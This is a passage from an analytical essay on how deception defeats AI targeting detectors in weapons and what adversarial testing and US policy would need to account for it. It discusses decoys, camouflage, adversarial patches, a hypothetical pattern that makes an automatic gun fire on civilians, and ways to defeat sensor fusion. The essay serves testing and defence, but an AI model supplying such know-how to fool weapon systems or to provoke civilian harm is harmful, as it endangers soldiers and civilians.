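Having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee human-level performance either. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator working like that will probably approve most of the decoys that the software mistakes for real targets.

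### Missed targets, wasted weapons and harm to civilians

A single failure rate also doesn't show who each failure harms. Missing a target helps the enemy, wasting a weapon loses the attacker money and time, and attacking the wrong place may kill civilians. Deception can make the first two failures more common without affecting the third.

| Deception | Missed targets | Wasted weapons | Harm to civilians |
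|---|---|---|---|
| Net over a truck in a wood | More | Little change | Little change |
| Dummy tanks in an empty field | More, if weapons run short | More | Little change |
| Dummy tanks in a village | More, if weapons run short | More | More |
| Attack boat disguised as a fishing boat | More | Little change | More, if defenders start firing at fishing boats |
| False signals that send a missile into a town | More | More | More |

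In the invented decoy example, the 35 wasted attacks would harm no civilians if all the decoys stood in empty fields. If 10 of the 50 decoys stood in villages, about seven attacks would land there. The detector's error rate would be the same in both cases, so predicting civilian deaths also requires knowing where the decoys are.

Kwik distinguishes enemies who want a weapon to hit civilians from those who only want it to hit something other than its intended target. He puts the British in the Second World War in the second group. They fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Presumably they wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, but the deception still endangered people in those neighbourhoods. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* raises a similar problem in Ukraine, where electronic warfare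 makes incoming missiles miss their targets and land elsewhere.

An enemy might also want a targeting system to kill civilians. In a hypothetical case from Kwik, someone at a market hands out bags printed with a pattern that makes an automatic gun treat the people carrying them as a threat. The resulting outrage could force an army to withdraw weapons that otherwise worked well. The pattern would have to work reliably on people in a crowd.

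Some false detections could protect civilians, at least for a while. Kwik describes a weapon that holds its fire when it detects too many civilians near a target. An enemy could make it detect civilians who aren't there, so it wouldn't fire and nobody would be hurt. But if the weapon's owners discovered the trick and made the weapon less cautious, real civilians would be in more danger.

Disguises create a similar danger. Reifschneider's speed checks together flagged 12.3% of the approaches by pleasure boats in the recorded traffic, all of which the study treated as harmless. These false alarms are a nuisance if a flag leads to a radio call or a visit from a patrol boat, but they could be fatal if it leads to automatic fire. Likewise, if an army made its tanks give off heat in the same pattern as buses, and its enemy retrained its weapons to attack that pattern, the weapons would miss fewer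 tanks but mistake more buses for tanks, putting passengers at risk.

The nearest military equivalent of a crash record would be a record of civilian harm, which would leave out most missed targets and wasted weapons. That record could look excellent even if nearly half of a weapon's attacks were on plywood decoys.

### Public figures for *q*, *a* and *b*

Of the three quantities, *b* has the most direct public figures for military systems, but they are rough. Maven's 60% in tests, and the success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, imply failure rates between 30% and 70%. The articles that report these success rates don't explain how the military counted a success, or whether anyone in the tests was hiding. Kraus's figure, that more than half of early detections were wrong, has a different denominator, the software's detections rather than the objects in front of the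 camera.

Even so, these rates are so far above the invented 1% that unfamiliar terrain may have caused more of Maven's failures than deception did. A forecast based on a car that works well in its home city could be too optimistic even without enemy deception.

The only evidence for *a* comes from experiments. Results for printed patches filmed from above vary widely. Stein and colleagues tested real camouflage but reported their results as average precision, and Reifschneider's range of 5% to 29% comes from patches that were never printed. None of these experiments used a detector known to be in a fielded weapon.

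No public source gives *q* for a weapon that finds its targets by camera. The closest figures are estimates that decoys make up 35% to 50% of the long-range drones Russia launches at Ukraine, but those decoys are meant mainly to fool radar.

An enemy will try to keep *a* above *b* by dropping tricks that don't work, so benign testing probably understates a detector's failure rate in war. But nobody has published *q*, *a* and *b* for the same system, and a crash rate isn't a measurement of *b*, so analysts have no multiplier for converting a crash rate into a weapon's failure rate.

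## What would testing have to include to account for deception?

An army could try to measure in trials how often a weapon fails under deception, since it can't get that rate from crash records. The trials would have to differ from tests for accidents, because an enemy can watch how the weapon behaves and change tactics.

### Accidents and opponents

Crash rate estimates get more precise as cars drive more miles. The IIHS study counted 64 serious Waymo crashes, and chance could easily move a count of 64 by about 8, or 12.5%. Over four times the distance, with the same roads and software, Waymo would have about 256 such crashes, and the uncertainty would fall to about 6%.

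Extra trials don't help in the same way if nobody has tried the trick that works. Suppose testers try 20 disguises equally often on a drone's detector, and 19 never work but one always does. The average failure rate is 5%. An enemy who finds the successful disguise will put it on every truck, and the detector will miss them all. In the worst case, the failure rate on deceptive inputs is therefore a maximum:

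*a* = max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₖ*)

Here *aᵢ* is the failure rate against trick *i*, and *k* is the number of tricks the enemy can find and afford. Testing one more trick can raise the highest rate found so far but can't lower it. An enemy who has to guess which trick works will do no better than the average failure rate, but one who has captured a drone to practise on may get close to the maximum.

A fixed collection of known tricks also becomes less useful as a test over time. The enemy adopts new tricks, as the expected short life of the striped paint on Russian trucks suggests, and developers gradually fit their model to the collection. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with terrain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. If developers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well at one test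 site, it may get worse in places that were in its training data but were never tested. For example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe could underperform in the tropics.

Testing with only an old collection of patterns can be misleading. If Liang and colleagues had used only the shirt patterns they took from earlier research, every current model would have looked safe, including YOLO11s, which a newly computed patch usually fooled.

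In an adaptive test, the attackers design tricks for the system being tested and revise them after seeing the results. A team might start with a description of the drone and some video of it in use, build a few disguises, fly the drone over them and improve the best ones. The developers would then retrain the detector, and the team would try again.

The result depends on how many designs the team tries. If each design has a 5% chance of deceiving the system, independently of the others, a team has a 40% chance of finding at least one that works in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. A report that "the team failed to deceive the system" therefore means little without the number of attempts and what the team knew about the model. Some tests should give the team access to the model's weights, since an enemy might recover them from a wreck.

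Testers also need to repeat the successful trials. If a team tests 20 disguises from the air three times each, and each disguise works half the time, it can expect two or three to work all three times by luck.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded work on such testing. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, supported research on defences and produced Armory, public software for testing them against attacks. Such software makes defences easier to compare, but it can't establish whether a deceptive pattern will still work once it is printed and a drone films it from 100 metres up. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to build a red team of specialists who attack their own side's AI-enabled battlefield equipment to find its weaknesses.

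### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main American rules. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures, so the later text is more explicit about deception.

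The 2012 version also said that testing would "ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023), in notes on the new text, called its replacement, "sufficient confidence," a softer requirement. It is softer, but also more realistic, because no test can guarantee performance against a trick the enemy hasn't invented yet. The words "realistic and practicable" may matter more, since someone has to decide which tricks qualify. A tester could cite Hartnett and colleagues' failure in the desert as a reason to leave out printed patches.

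The directive's definition of failure includes decoys, spoofing, jamming and other enemy countermeasures, as well as software errors and unexpected situations. Developers must minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing "unintended engagements" (attacks on the wrong people or objects) to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. Missing a tank under a net is a failure but not an unintended engagement. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

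The testing rules apply to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, even if their software finds possible targets and flags them to the operator. This exempts systems that deception can still defeat, because an operator can't select a truck that the software never flags.

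Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose closer oversight of any weapon that depends on machine learning and uses it to help decide on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI weapons, caused by wider disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

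Two of the directive's requirements could conflict when an enemy adopts a new disguise. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But if the expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval, the modified weapon needs a new senior review. A retrained detector might be ready in days and then have to wait for three officials to review it. The department could avoid this delay by approving the weapon for a broad range of countermeasures from the start, or the deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in an urgent case. In either case, fewer people would check whether the retraining had caused new errors.

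President Donald Trump ordered changes to these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. The range appears in a paragraph about access to computing power, so it may be a computing facility rather than a site for testing trucks and drones.

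NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text requires "rigorous" testing of AI and says that weapons should resist adversarial attacks and spoofing, but it doesn't specify how many tricks to try, who should design them or how much they should know about the model. One weapon could pass after a week of attempts by skilled attackers, and another after a few flights over a camouflage net.

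Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed update could compress testing. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the department had assessed the risk that an enemy might manipulate a weapon into killing allied soldiers or civilians so that the host country would restrict or end American use of its bases and airspace. A test of whether the weapon can find hidden tanks would miss this risk. Testers would also need to check whether someone could make the weapon attack a friendly vehicle.

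Outside the United States, developers may have even fewer standards to meet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how countries design, validate or deploy military AI, and say that current certification procedures, which were developed for conventional weapons, offer little guidance on AI.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to retrain the detector on each new disguise. Developers can prepare for nets and branches in advance by training it on edited photographs like those of Stein and colleagues, but they can't edit in a disguise that nobody has thought of.

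Developers may also be slow to learn that they need new pictures. When a drone attacks a dummy tank, its video may reveal the mistake. When its detector misses a real tank, it reports nothing, and the army may not find out until the tank opens fire or another sensor finds it. Developers are therefore more likely to get the pictures they need for retraining from decoys than from well-camouflaged tanks.

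Adversarial training on computed attacks has a narrower use. It can make a model perform worse in fog, so tests of this defence should include ordinary bad weather and other kinds of attack.

Some defences against patches come with a mathematical guarantee. In one design, a classifier labels an image many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical strip, and the most common label wins. The strips start at every pixel position across the image and wrap around at the edge. If each strip is *s* pixels wide and the patch is *m* pixels wide, the patch can appear in at most *m* + *s* − 1 strips. At worst it switches all of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, so the result can't change if the lead is greater than

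2(*m* + *s* − 1)

Suppose a tank fills an image 224 pixels wide, the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 32. The patch can affect 50 strips, so "tank" needs a lead of more than 100 votes. If 170 strips vote for "tank" and 54 for "truck", the lead is 116, and no pattern on a patch of that width could change the result.

The guarantee is much harder to obtain for a distant vehicle. A truck 40 pixels wide appears in only 58 strips. A patch 16 pixels wide on its roof can affect 34 of them, so "truck" would need to lead by more than 68 votes. Even if all 58 strips voted "truck" and the rest abstained, the lead would be too small. Developers could first enlarge the area around the truck, but they would need a detector to locate the truck, and the patch might fool that detector.

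The guarantee also applies only to a single patch no wider than the stated limit, so it doesn't cover paint over the whole truck. Even within that limit, it means only that the patch won't change the label. If the classifier already mistakes a plywood dummy for a tank, it will still do so with the patch added.

Adding a thermal camera gives the enemy a second sensor to fool, but the benefit depends on how the software combines the two. As an invented example, suppose that an ordinary camera misses 30% of camouflaged trucks and accepts 50% of decoys as real, while a thermal camera misses 20% and accepts 30%. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

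| The software reports an object if | Camouflaged trucks missed | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| either camera detects it | 6% | 65% |
| both cameras detect it | 44% | 15% |

If the weapon accepts a target when either camera detects one, it handles camouflage well but is easily fooled by decoys. Requiring both cameras to agree makes decoys less effective but camouflage more so. An enemy who learns which rule the weapon uses can choose the better deception. The same deception may also fool both cameras, since an insulating net can hide a truck from both, and some of Russia's inflatable decoys reportedly imitate heat. Testing each camera separately would miss these shared errors, so the opposing team has to try to deceive the combined system.

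Human confirmation should work best against conspicuous patterns computed to fool software. Sharma and colleagues describe visibility to people as the only limitation of these patch attacks. They report that attempts to make patches less noticeable, such as disguising one as a QR code so that it looks less suspicious than coloured noise, have usually made them less effective. A person who has time to study the picture may therefore catch a strong patch that fools the software.

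Human confirmation helps less when the software misses a target, when decoys are good, or when operators are rushed. Testers should therefore include real operators in the trial, with the same screens, workload and time pressure they would have in combat, and count how many of the software's errors the operators correct.

### Test ranges and an opposing team

Cummings proposes physical test ranges for military AI and detailed testing protocols that countries would develop together. She doesn't expect the United States to lead, because it has cut its AI testing staff. She suggests partnerships between the United Nations, NATO and interested countries. Public-private partnerships could share the cost. She warns that an army relying on simulation might never find the kind of hidden faults that driving on real roads exposed in self-driving cars.

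The attack experiments support her on physical testing, though for a different reason. Simulation can overstate or understate the danger of an attack, and only a physical test will show which. A purely digital test would have exaggerated the danger from Hartnett and colleagues' patches, while McAfee's laboratory model made a production camera look harder to fool than it was.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest another danger if test ranges are inadequate, which is that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do may lead governments to seek out conflicts in which to test them.

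Physical testing takes many flights, however. To show with 95% confidence that one disguise works less than 5% of the time, a drone would have to fly over it 59 times without being fooled once. Repeating this at three heights, by day and by night, would take 354 flights for one disguise and one version of the software. Testers would probably have to search for promising tricks on a computer and save the flights for the best ones. That search would miss any trick that works only outdoors, so some flights should go to cheap improvised disguises that nobody has simulated.

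Each test flight should cover the whole approach, from the drone's first view of the truck to impact. Some production cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. If the drone does the same with objects, scoring each image separately would count failing to detect the truck late in the approach as a failure, even when the drone still hit it.

Testing on a range alone would mostly reveal accidental failures, because nobody there would be trying to deceive the detector. Testing would also need an opposing team that tries to do so. Its members should work independently of the developers and benefit from finding failures, since a developer who also designs the tricks has an incentive to choose ones the weapon can handle. The team would also need a set budget, because a weapon that only an expensive decoy can fool is less vulnerable than one that a tin of paint can fool.

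Even a good team would have favourite methods. If it attacked every new weapon, developers would learn to defend against those particular methods, much as they can overfit a weapon to one landscape. Countries that shared test ranges could also exchange teams, and a unit back from the front might contribute tricks that engineers wouldn't consider.

### Why armies may keep the results secret

Cummings wants testing partnerships to make military AI more transparent, and she credits shared accident reports with solving problems that automation caused in commercial aviation in the 1990s. Airlines could share those reports at little risk, because hardly anyone would use them to cause another accident. But an enemy who read that a drone misses trucks under a certain net would know which net to buy. Even an overall error rate could help an enemy decide whether to spend money on decoys or on air defences.

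DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to share any information about specific weapons under the directive's review process. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming". The White House memorandum calls for the new testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" and provides for publication only "where appropriate".

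It is reasonable for an army to keep a successful trick secret while the weakness remains. But if it keeps the whole test secret, outsiders can't tell whether the weapon was tested properly. The army could publish the size of the opposing team, how long it worked, what access it had to the model and whether it was independent of the developer, without describing any trick that worked. It could show the failure rates and the tricks themselves to cleared inspectors or close allies. An ally who may have to fight alongside the weapon has particular reason to want to know whether an enemy could trick it into attacking friendly troops.
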